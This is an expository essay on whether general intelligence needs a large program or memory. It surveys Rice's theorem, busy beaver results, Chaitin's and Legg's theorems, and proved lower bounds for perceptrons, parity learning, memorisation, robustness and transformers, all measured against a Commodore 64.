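Only finitely many programs fit on a machine with finite memory, so in principle someone could test each one for general intelligence. The halting problem and Rice's theorem don't rule out a mechanical check of this kind, because both concern machines with unlimited memory. As Cogliati correctly points out in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, mathematicians can prove things about a machine with finite memory that they could not prove otherwise. The number of programs is still a serious obstacle.

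### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops when it runs on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

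In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

General intelligence is a property of this kind, provided that at least one program has it. Call that program B, and suppose there were a perfect detector for general intelligence. To find out whether a program A stops on some input, one could write a program T that runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then behaves like B. T is generally intelligent if A stops, but otherwise it never gets past running A. Applying the detector to T would therefore show whether A stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

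The proof depends on letting A run with no limit on time or memory. If an intelligent program has to answer by a deadline, anyone can test T by running it until then. Rice's theorem also allows a detector that sometimes returns "unknown", as Cogliati's AGIT function may.

### Every run ends or repeats

A machine with m bits of memory and no outside input must stop or start repeating itself within 2^m steps, so the halting problem for such a machine is solvable. One way to solve it is to run two copies, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine is in a loop, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one and their memory contents match.

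A memory of 64 KiB, or 524,288 bits, has 2^524,288 possible contents, which is about 10^157,826. Each is a possible starting point, consisting of a program and any data stored with it, so the count covers every program that fits. Marvin Minsky observed, according to the Santa Fe Institute's educational site Complexity Explorer, that even systems with a few hundred elements would need longer than the age of the universe to go through all their states. A supercomputer that examined 10^18 contents a second would take two weeks to check every possible content of a ten-byte memory and nearly ten years for an eleven-byte one.

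The check would need little memory. To find out which starting contents lead the machine to stop eventually, a computer needs 64 KiB for a copy of the machine, 64 KiB to track which starting contents it is testing, and 64 KiB to count steps. A late-1980s home computer with 512 KiB had enough memory to complete the check, given enough time.

### Examining one candidate

A test for general intelligence is harder to run than a test for halting because it is interactive. An examiner gives the program tasks, and the next question may depend on the program's last answer. The same program might do well in one conversation and badly in another, so a single run is not enough to determine whether it is generally intelligent.

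If the examiner is also a program, the two programs together form a closed machine with a larger memory, so every run of the pair again ends or repeats. This works only if the test is exact enough to program. Human examiners would have to conduct up to 10^157,826 examinations, and their verdicts would not be a proof.

Each examination would also have to be long. Suppose it consists of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Choosing the questions at random after fixing the program normally prevents it from storing the answers. But a check of every possible memory content would include programs that happen to hold the right answers to whatever questions the examiner draws. Such a program would pass, disproving the claim that nothing on the machine can. Each answer takes two bits, so the answers to 262,144 questions would fill the whole memory. The examination would have to be longer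 than that to be sure of excluding lucky programs. At ten seconds a question, it would last more than 30 days, not counting time for learning.

Most candidates would not get that far, since random bytes rarely make a working program. Many would crash almost at once, and one crash can rule out a huge number of candidates. If a program crashes after reading only ten bytes of memory, every candidate with the same ten bytes in the same places crashes too, whatever the other 65,526 bytes contain. The amount of computation needed for the check therefore depends mostly on the programs that keep running and do something complicated.

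### Is there a general shortcut?

Predicting a program's behaviour from its text would remove the need to run it, but complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt that any fast method can do this for all programs with limited memory.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One problem in PSPACE is to decide whether a given program will stop if it has only m bits of memory. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. The translation is easy because every problem in PSPACE has a program that solves it with limited memory, and one can alter that program to stop if the answer is yes and loop forever if it is no.

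A fast method for predicting these programs would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including deciding who wins certain board games under perfect play on boards of any size. Most complexity theorists believe such a method is impossible, but nobody has proved it. Checking all programs of m bits is still a problem in PSPACE, as long as the examiner is itself a program with modest memory, because a computer can test the programs one at a time and reuse the same memory.

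PSPACE-completeness is an obstacle to methods that must work for every program, but it doesn't rule out a short proof about one machine and one well-chosen task. The proof about random vocabulary in the previous section covers every program on a Commodore 64 in a few lines, because it depends only on the number of possible memory contents, not on what the programs do.

### Five states and six

Work on the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how far people have got in determining what every program of a given size does. The programs are Turing machines with an endless tape of squares that all start as 0. At each step, the machine looks up a rule for its current state and the symbol in front of it. The rule gives a symbol to write (0 or 1), a direction to move, and the next state. A machine may lack some rules, and it stops if it needs one of them.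 S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before it stops.

A machine with n states has 2n rules, and there are 4n + 1 choices for each, counting a missing rule. That makes

(4n + 1)^(2n)

machines. With five states there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, so specifying one of them takes only 44 bits.

The values of S for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted a year later that nobody would ever prove this was the five-state maximum. An online group of mostly amateurs proved it in 2024.

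*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group avoided having to run all 16.7 trillion machines. Their program fills in a rule only when the machine first needs it. For example, if the first rule is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine rules. This settles all 21^9 machines with that first rule, or 794 billion, at once. The program also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. These two shortcuts left 181,385,789 machines, and automatic methods settled all but 13 of them.

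Those 13 needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, too many to simulate. The proof for another is nearly 7,000 lines long. The group wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and the check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the same community, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude in July 2026 to translate all but two of the cases into Lean, another proof checker. The remaining two were done by 25 July.

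There are 25^12 machines with six states, and specifying one takes 56 bits, or seven bytes. The current six-state record is so long that the number can't physically be written out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 unsolved machines on 30 October 2026, or 608 counting equivalent machines once. AI is speeding up the work, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of a clear rise in solved machines in September 2026 to AI solvers.

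For some of the remaining machines, deciding whether they ever stop is equivalent to solving a hard problem in number theory. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies a simple rule. If the number x is even, replace it with 3x/2, and if it is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that if odd and even numbers turned up like coin tosses, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has proved that Antihydra never stops, and its rule resembles the Collatz problem, which has been unsolved since the 1930s. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know that Brady's prediction was wrong.

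A memory of 64 KiB has over 9,000 times as many bits as the description of a six-state machine. But the comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because Antihydra has unlimited tape. A Commodore 64 program that followed the same rule and stored each number in binary would run out of memory in fewer than 900,000 rounds, since the number grows by about half each time. Running the program would be enough to find out whether it stopped before then. Whether a program stops is, however, a much simpler question than whether it is intelligent.

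### Programs that a formal system cannot settle

With unlimited tape, some machines run forever even though a given formal system cannot prove that they do. ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, is a standard set of axioms for mathematics. One can build a machine that goes through every possible proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But ZF cannot prove this, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

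Such machines can be small. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit one in 2016, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* shows the size falling from 432 states to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026, with help from ChatGPT and Claude. By the formula above, specifying a 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits, or 524 bytes. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine for New Foundations, an alternative set theory.

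A 524-byte description would easily fit on a Commodore 64, but the search through ZF's proofs would soon run out of memory or start to repeat. ZF could in principle prove which of these would happen, because a record of the run would be a proof.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin used a similar search to show how little a formal system can prove about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of bits. To prove that a string has low complexity, one only has to show a short program that prints it. Chaitin's theorem is about proofs that a string has high complexity.

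Suppose F is a consistent formal system that can verify finite computations, and a 10,000-bit program can list all of F's proofs in order of length. With added instructions, the program could stop at the first proof that some particular string has complexity above 20,000 bits, and print that string. Writing the number 20,000 takes only 15 bits, so the complete program is still far shorter than 20,000 bits.

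If the search succeeded, this short program would print a string that F proves no program of up to 20,000 bits can print. F could also prove the opposite, with a proof that lists each step of the program's run. Since F is consistent, the search must go on forever, so F contains no proof that any particular string has complexity above 20,000 bits.

The same argument works for any threshold L larger than the length of the search program. That length is roughly a constant c, for the axioms, rules and search instructions, plus the log₂ L bits needed to write L. F can therefore never prove that anything has a complexity above a certain limit, which depends on its axioms.

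Yet nearly all long strings have a complexity above the limit. There are 2^30,000 strings of 30,000 bits and fewer than 2^20,001 programs of up to 20,000 bits, so fewer than one in 2^9,999 of these strings has a program that short. A record of 30,000 coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 20,000, but F cannot prove this for any such record.

The limit is probably low. For a related theorem about prediction programs, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) puts the limit at around 1,000 bits, given reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. The 215-state machine that searches all of ZF's proofs can be described in about 4,200 bits, so a few thousand bits may be enough for Chaitin's search too. Both figures are far below the 524,288 bits of a Commodore 64's memory.

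This undermines any attempt to prove that a particular behaviour needs a long program, if the program may use unlimited time and working memory. Suppose someone writes down everything a fluent speaker would say in reply to a fixed list of questions. Even if no program under 64 KiB could produce that text, nobody could prove this from the usual axioms of mathematics. Nobody has proved that an adult's knowledge of English can't be described in 64 KiB, and for any exact record of that knowledge, Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody will without much more complicated axioms or a limit on the program's time or memory.

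Replacing the exact text with a test that many programs could pass does not help if a computer can mark the test. Suppose F proved that no program of up to 64 KiB passes some such test, although a longer program does. A short program could search F's proofs until it found one of this kind, try every program until one passed the test, and then imitate that program. The short program would then pass the test too, contradicting the proof. This argument may not apply to tasks that no computer can mark.

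It doesn't affect the proof about random vocabulary either. The examiner chooses the pairing of words and concepts after the program is fixed, and the proof depends only on how many pairings the machine's memory must be able to distinguish. It doesn't involve a claim that any particular pairing is complex.

### What a cap on time or memory changes

Chaitin's search program is short, but it may run for an extremely long time and need vast memory to write out proofs. If programs must finish within a set time, the search program no longer qualifies and the contradiction disappears.

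Complexity with a time cap is also computable. To find the shortest program that prints a string within a million steps, one can run every program for a million steps, starting with the shortest, until one prints it. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits, so running them all takes about 2 × 10^15 steps. A computer that does ten billion steps a second would need about two and a half days, and each additional bit of program length would double that time.

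A memory cap has the same effect, because every run then ends or repeats. Legg considers a similar cap for his prediction problem, on the memory of the machine that generates the sequence, but rejects it because it would make that machine a finite-state machine and the problem trivial. He means trivial in theory, where any finite number of steps is acceptable, even 2^524,288.

For a Commodore 64 and an exactly specified test, either some program passes or there is a proof that none does. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find out which. If none does, a complete record of the check would prove it, but that record could have as many as 10^157,826 entries. A usable proof would have to rule out programs in enormous groups, as the five-state proof does with the 794 billion machines that drift off to the right.

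## Does generality itself require a large program?

Planning depends on prediction, since a planner has to anticipate the results of each action. In the paper that puts the limits of proof at around 1,000 bits, Legg asks how large a program must be to predict well across subjects. His answer is the closest thing to a lower bound on general ability. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out such a bound, because no computer could check whether a program passes Legg's test.

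### Learning to predict

Legg considers endless sequences of bits that some program can generate, and measures each one by its Kolmogorov complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It must always produce a guess, but it may use unlimited time and memory. It "learns to predict" a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody knows when it has made the last one.

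A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A record of 30,000 coin tosses, repeated forever, almost certainly has a complexity of about 30,000 bits. Yet a short program can check whether the bits so far consist of an opening followed by a repeating block, and guess that the block will continue. It makes mistakes at first, but it eventually finds the right block, whatever its length. This example leaves open whether a single short program could learn every sequence.

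### The opposite sequence

Legg shows that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any predictor p, one can build a sequence by running p on the bits so far and adding the opposite of its guess as the next bit, so p is wrong about every bit.

Suppose p first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last bit will repeat. The first bit of the opposite sequence is 1, so p guesses 1 next, and the second bit is 0. The whole sequence is 1010101..., a very simple pattern that p never learns.

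A program that writes the opposite sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for running it and flipping the result. If these instructions take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most c bits more than that of p.

Replacing firm guesses with probabilities doesn't help the predictor p. The program can write whichever bit p gives the lower probability, and p then does no better than coin tosses. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam showed that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern.

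A program can't avoid the problem by averaging over all computable predictors, with more weight for those that have done well so far. On every sequence, this average would do almost as well as the best predictor, but no program can compute it, because no program can list exactly the predictors that always produce a guess. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, is also not computable.

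### The size of a general predictor

Suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits. It cannot learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

By Legg's main theorem, a program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

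Legg also describes a predictor that is only slightly longer than this minimum. Some programs of up to n bits eventually stop producing output, and no general method can identify them, but the predictor only needs the number h of programs that produce output forever. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. It then chooses one that matches the k bits seen so far and copies its next bit. Once k exceeds the longest finite output, only the h endless programs can write k + 1 bits, and after enough bits every program that still matches generates the right sequence. Writing down h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 this is 1,021 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions.

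For each predictor there is a sequence that contradicts its every guess, and some sequences are too hard for all short predictors at once. To generate one, a program finds all predictors shorter than n bits, picks the one with the fewest mistakes so far, and writes the opposite of its guess. The chosen predictor is therefore wrong at every step, so none of these predictors ever stops making mistakes. The sequence's complexity is only slightly above n.

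The theorem also holds if the measure of complexity includes running time or memory. Flipping a bit takes almost no time or space, so generating the opposite of p's predictions takes hardly more than running p. Two Commodore 64s running the same prediction program could demonstrate this. A simple gate flips the second machine's guess, and both machines receive the result as the next bit, so the first machine is wrong every time, whatever the program.

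### Predictors that nobody can certify

Legg's theorem leads to another about proofs. For any consistent formal system F strong enough to express such claims, there is a level m such that, for every n greater than m, F cannot prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg's construction shows that such programs exist for every n.

The proof reuses Chaitin's search to look for a proof that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If the search found one, the short search program would print p, so p's complexity would be far below n when n is large. But by Legg's main theorem, any such predictor must have complexity of about n or more, so the search never succeeds.

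The missing knowledge is the value of h. One could write a separate predictor for every possible value, and one of them would work, but for large n, F cannot prove which one.

Legg estimates m at around 1,000 bits but gives no calculation. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental beyond some point. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) see "no hope" for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data.

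In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) applies both theorems to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to earn rewards. They must predict, at least implicitly, which actions will be rewarded, so very powerful ones must be complex too. For example, an environment could reward an agent for guessing the next bit and then always produce the opposite bit, so the agent never earned a reward. But for an agent of 10,000 bits, this environment might have a weight of only about 2^−10,000 in the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, too little to noticeably affect the agent's score.

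The theorem about proofs still allows someone to build a powerful predictor and test it. It also allows proofs that small programs are not powerful predictors, and Legg's main theorem is one. A program on a Commodore 64 has a complexity of at most about 524,288 bits, the size of the memory. No such program can learn every sequence of complexity up to slightly more than that. To turn this into a compute limit for AGI, one would have to show that every general intelligence can learn all those sequences.

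### A short program that learns almost everything

Another of Legg's results, Lemma 6.2, shows that nobody will ever encounter the sequences that require a large predictor. A single short program can learn to predict every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. For the 100th bit, this limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take a supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. Legg notes that faster-growing limits, such as 2^(2^n), would also work.

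After seeing n bits, the short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It discards those whose output does not match the bits seen, then predicts the next bit using the first remaining program in a fixed order. If a fast enough program generates the sequence, the predictor eventually settles on a program that predicts the remaining bits correctly.

The predictor takes about 2^(2n+2) steps to make each guess, where n is the number of bits it has read. At ten billion steps a second, the guess after 30 bits would take about 15 years, and the guess after 40 bits about 15 million years. If the shortest program for a sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor won't try it until it has read 1,000 bits.

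Any method of generating a sequence that defeats this predictor must repeatedly exceed the time allowance. By the 200th bit the allowance is already about 10^60 steps, too many to complete in a human lifetime. A short predictor with unlimited time and memory is enough for every sequence that a physical machine could produce at length, so generality itself doesn't require a large program.

Even the shortest general learner needs some built-in preference, because data alone never determine what comes next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they are split equally among the possible values at 0. Most people would guess 0, because they prefer the simple rule that the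 function returns its input. A preference for short programs favors the same rule and takes very little code.

Ebtekar and colleagues also compare predictors with a version of Solomonoff's method that has access to all the information available beforehand. They prove that a predictor can do better than this ideal only to the extent that its own code already contains additional information about the data. Since the ideal has unlimited computing power, a real program may also need extra code to run faster, but it does not need the extra code for generality.

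### Could a short predictor be fast?

A fast version of the short predictor would leave little room for any compute limit, but cryptography gives good reason to think none exists. Much of modern encryption depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. According to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), they exist if and only if universal extrapolation, a general method for continuing computer-generated data, is infeasible. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls the assumption that no one-way functions exist "seemingly implausible".

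A cipher with a secret 128-bit key can quickly produce a long stream of bits that looks random. The short predictor could learn the stream by trying programs until it found one containing the key, but that would take far too long. A predictor that already contained the key would be both short and fast, so such streams are hard to predict because of the time needed to find the key, not the size of the program required.

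Many useful kinds of learning don't require predicting everything that happens. A doctor can learn to diagnose patients without being able to predict who will walk in next. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a process that produces a series of cases, where a fixed rule gives each case a yes-or-no label. If the rule belongs to a sufficiently simple class, an algorithm can learn to label the cases with a shrinking share of mistakes. The same algorithm works for every process that a computer can imitate within a set polynomial time limit, including processes whose next case it could not learn to predict. However, it needs a subroutine that finds a rule to fit the labels so far.

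### People would fail too

The opposite-sequence argument also applies to human brains, provided that a computer can simulate one. The computer would show the simulated person the same bits as the real person and make each new bit the opposite of the simulated person's guess. The real person might notice that every guess was wrong and start reversing them, but the simulated person would do the same at the same moment, so the reversed guesses would also be wrong. If the simulation took up ten gigabytes, Byrnes's original estimate for the memory an AGI needs, the person would fail to predict a sequence with a complexity of at most about 80 billion bits.

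The Commodore 64 fails at a much lower level, but Legg's theorem can't be used to set a level of complexity that people can handle and it can't. The theorem would exclude the Commodore 64 at a million bits, but people would fail there too, because they can't predict an encrypted stream. The program for a simple cipher with its key probably takes up no more than a few thousand bits, so any level that people could pass would have to be below that. At such a level, the theorem would exclude only programs shorter than a few thousand bits, and a Commodore 64 can hold a program a hundred times as long.

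Legg's test also requires correct predictions forever, which no machine with a fixed memory can make even for some very simple sequences. One such sequence lists all strings of bits in order, without commas: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A very short program with unlimited memory predicts it perfectly. A machine with a fixed memory eventually runs out of room to keep count, but a Commodore 64 could continue until the strings were hundreds of thousands of bits long, a point it would not reach within the lifetime of the universe. Failing such a test is no evidence that the machine lacks intelligence. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that a theory of intelligence should cover only sequences that a learner can handle with practical resources.

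### Machines of similar power

Legg's theorem shows that no machine can predict everything that machines of about its own power can produce. This is true of a Commodore 64, a human brain and any superintelligence that runs on a computer.

*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) proves a stronger separation for some whole classes of predictors. One is the class of primitive-recursive programs, in which the number of times each loop will run is fixed before the loop starts. It includes programs with astronomically long running times. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every predictor in the class is wrong about half the time in the long run, while the share of mistakes made by a predictor outside the class approaches zero. Similar gaps separate the levels within the class, starting with predictors that have a fixed amount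 of memory. Greater computing power therefore allows better prediction, at least in the limit.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* turns the opposite sequence into a game in which a predictor tries to guess each bit and an evader tries to produce a bit that the predictor will get wrong. If either side has enough computing power to simulate every possible opponent, it always wins, so Hibbard calls the game an arms race for computing resources. His software experiments suggest that the same is true of programs with modest resources. An evader that beats one predictor will lose to another with enough power to simulate the evader. The outcome depends on the two sides' relative computing power, so the game doesn't set a minimum amount of computing power for general intelligence.

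## What minimum sizes have been proved for particular tasks?

Legg's theorem sets a minimum size for programs that pass a test no person could pass. Mathematicians have also proved minimum sizes for much more specific tasks. If every general intelligence had to be able to do one of those tasks, the minimum size for that task would be a compute limit for AGI.

### Perceptrons

The perceptron is a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines cannot do.

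The simplest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), where the right output is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a short proof that no choice of weights lets a perceptron compute XOR. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so the threshold cannot be negative. Either input alone must produce a "yes", so each weight must exceed the threshold. With both inputs on, the total is the sum of the two weights, which also exceeds the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes".

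*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) explains that Minsky and Papert went well beyond XOR to properties of a whole picture, such as parity (whether the number of black points is odd) and connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece). Their perceptron had a set of preliminary detectors, each of which examines some of the points and contributes a weighted vote. To compute parity, at least one detector has to examine every point in the picture. For connectedness, no fixed number of points per detector is enough for pictures of every size.

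Three long horizontal lines show why connectedness is hard for a perceptron if each detector covers only a small area. Suppose a short vertical stroke at the left end joins either the top two lines or the bottom two, and another stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is connected only if the strokes join different pairs. No detector covers both ends, so moving one stroke changes only what the detectors at that end add to the perceptron's total. The perceptron therefore has to compute XOR again, and it fails for the same reason.

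These theorems cover machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer makes XOR easy to compute. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. According to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), Minsky and Papert mistakenly conjectured that multilayer machines would have similar limits. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) calls their book one of the main causes of scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that Minsky and Papert disagreed in their 1988 edition, arguing that perceptron research had already slowed down before 1969 for lack of new results.

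A Commodore 64 can compute the parity of a stream of any length with one bit of working memory, which it flips whenever a 1 arrives. The parity theorem therefore applies to perceptrons, not to small machines in general. People can also judge parity and connectedness, but they usually have to count the points for the first and trace the line for the second, and a perceptron cannot work step by step.

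### Learning a secret parity

Learning a parity rule from examples takes far more memory than applying one. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) considers a learner that has to discover a secret string of n bits. Each example is a random n-bit string with a label, which is 1 if the string and the secret share a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. If the secret is 1011, the example 0110 is labeled 1 because it shares one 1 with the secret, and 1001 is labeled 0 because it shares two.

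Each example is an equation about the secret, and slightly more than n of them are usually enough to solve for it by elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Storing the equations takes about n² bits, or n²/4 with careful bookkeeping. The learner could instead store one guess at the secret, test it on new examples, and move on to the next guess if it fails. That takes little more than n bits of memory, but the learner may have to try as many as 2^n guesses.

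Raz proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. The proof covers every program because it treats a learner only as a set of memory states and a rule for moving between them.

The Commodore 64 has 524,288 bits of memory, which is less than n²/25 once n reaches 3,621. Elimination would work up to about n = 1,400, so the sizes in between remain undecided. With 2 MiB, memory is less than n²/25 for n above 20,480. These figures are only illustrative, because Raz's theorem is asymptotic and doesn't specify how fast the exponential grows. If it grows slowly, it might not be much of an obstacle at n = 3,621.

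The bound is unusually strong because the learner can't look at an old example again unless it has stored it. In Williams's theorem on time and memory, by contrast, a machine can reread its input without storing it. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) shows that a similar bound holds even if the learner can go through the examples any fixed number of times. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) extends the learning theorem to more complicated rules, in which combinations of inputs affect the label.

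A general intelligence does not need this skill. Nobody could learn a secret parity of 3,621 bits in their head. Someone with enough paper could use elimination, but it would take billions of one-digit steps, or centuries at one step a second, and the paper would count as memory. Raz suggests using the theorem in cryptography. Two people who share a secret string can use it to encrypt short messages, and an eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory cannot read them unless the pair use the secret an exponential number of times.

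### Examples that appear only once

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove a bound for tasks that look more like everyday learning. In one task, which resembles bird-watching, each species has its own set of fixed features, and every other feature varies at random from bird to bird. Someone who has seen only one bird of a species cannot tell which of its features are typical. To have the best chance of recognising the next one, they must remember nearly all of that bird's features, including a scratch on the beak.

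In general, suppose the training data has n examples, each with d yes-or-no features. If many categories appear only once in the data, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store a fixed share of all n × d bits. Most of what it stores is irrelevant to the task. With 1,000 features per bird, storing 525 birds in full would take more memory than a Commodore 64 has. Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, a simplified version of what language models do.

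The minimum size shrinks as the learner gets more data. After seeing many birds of each species, the learner can tell which features matter and forget the rest. For some of these tasks, the final model can then be exponentially smaller. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds the same tradeoff in other simple classification tasks. As in the random vocabulary test, the examiner chooses the species at random after fixing the program.

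The proof also assumes that the categories are independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification for language and images. Real species share features such as feathers and beaks, so knowing one species helps with the next. But the most important condition for a compute limit is that accuracy must be close to the best possible. People forget most details of a bird they saw once and make more mistakes as a result, and a general intelligence could do the same.

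### Fitting data smoothly

Fitting n data points usually takes about n adjustable numbers, or parameters, since each point is one equation to satisfy. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that fitting the points smoothly, so that a small change in input causes only a small change in output, can take about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of each point. A network that isn't smooth might read a handwritten 3 as an 8 after a few pixels changed slightly.

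With p parameters, the steepest slope of the fitted function must be at least about

√(nd / p)

leaving out constants and smaller factors. For images of 784 pixels, a network with only n parameters would need a slope of about √784 = 28, while one with 784 times as many parameters could manage with a slope of about 1.

The main step of the proof is a counting argument. For any one function with slope L, chosen before seeing the data, the chance that it fits n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A memory of m bits can specify at most 2^m functions, so unless m is at least around nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits. This argument doesn't assume a neural network, so it also covers other programs that fit the data smoothly.

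The theorem has three conditions. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and changing one slightly must change the function only slightly. The inputs must be spread out so that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them, a property called isoperimetry. The labels must be partly random, and the function must fit them more closely than anyone could predict them given that randomness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry condition but proves a weaker minimum slope for neural networks, about √(n/p), without the factor of d. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions to other ways of measuring error.

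Bubeck and Sellke compare their formula with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The images vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow, so Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The formula then gives a minimum of one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, networks began to resist small changes to the images at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about three million. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

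Even if the ImageNet figure were right, it would not be a minimum for general intelligence. Smoothness may well be necessary, since people's vision is fairly smooth in this sense, but a child who learns to read digits from cards doesn't have to reproduce the mistakes on a few mislabelled ones. Similarly, Bubeck and Sellke point out that their conclusion need not hold for a network if its training stops before it starts to fit the noise.

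### Transformers with a fixed number of layers

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions through a few channels called attention heads. In the decoder-only design used in most chat models, a position can gather information only from itself and earlier positions. Each head can carry only a limited number of bits, so researchers can prove that a given number of layers cannot do certain tasks.

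Suppose a prompt lists singers' birth years and Nobel Prize winners, followed by the question of who won the physics prize in the year Maria Callas was born. Answering requires composing two functions, one from singer to year and one from year to winner. A single layer retrieves all its information at once, so it has to retrieve information from the list of winners before it has found the year 1923. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot do this reliably once the lists are too long for its size.

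*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses a simple argument for a related task, finding the next step in a network of M links. In the argument, Alice holds M bits and sends Bob one message, after which Bob must name the bit at a position unknown to Alice. Her message must contain about M bits because Bob might need any of them. If a small one-layer transformer could always find the next step, Alice and Bob could use it to get by with a much shorter message. The layer's capacity must therefore grow in proportion to M.

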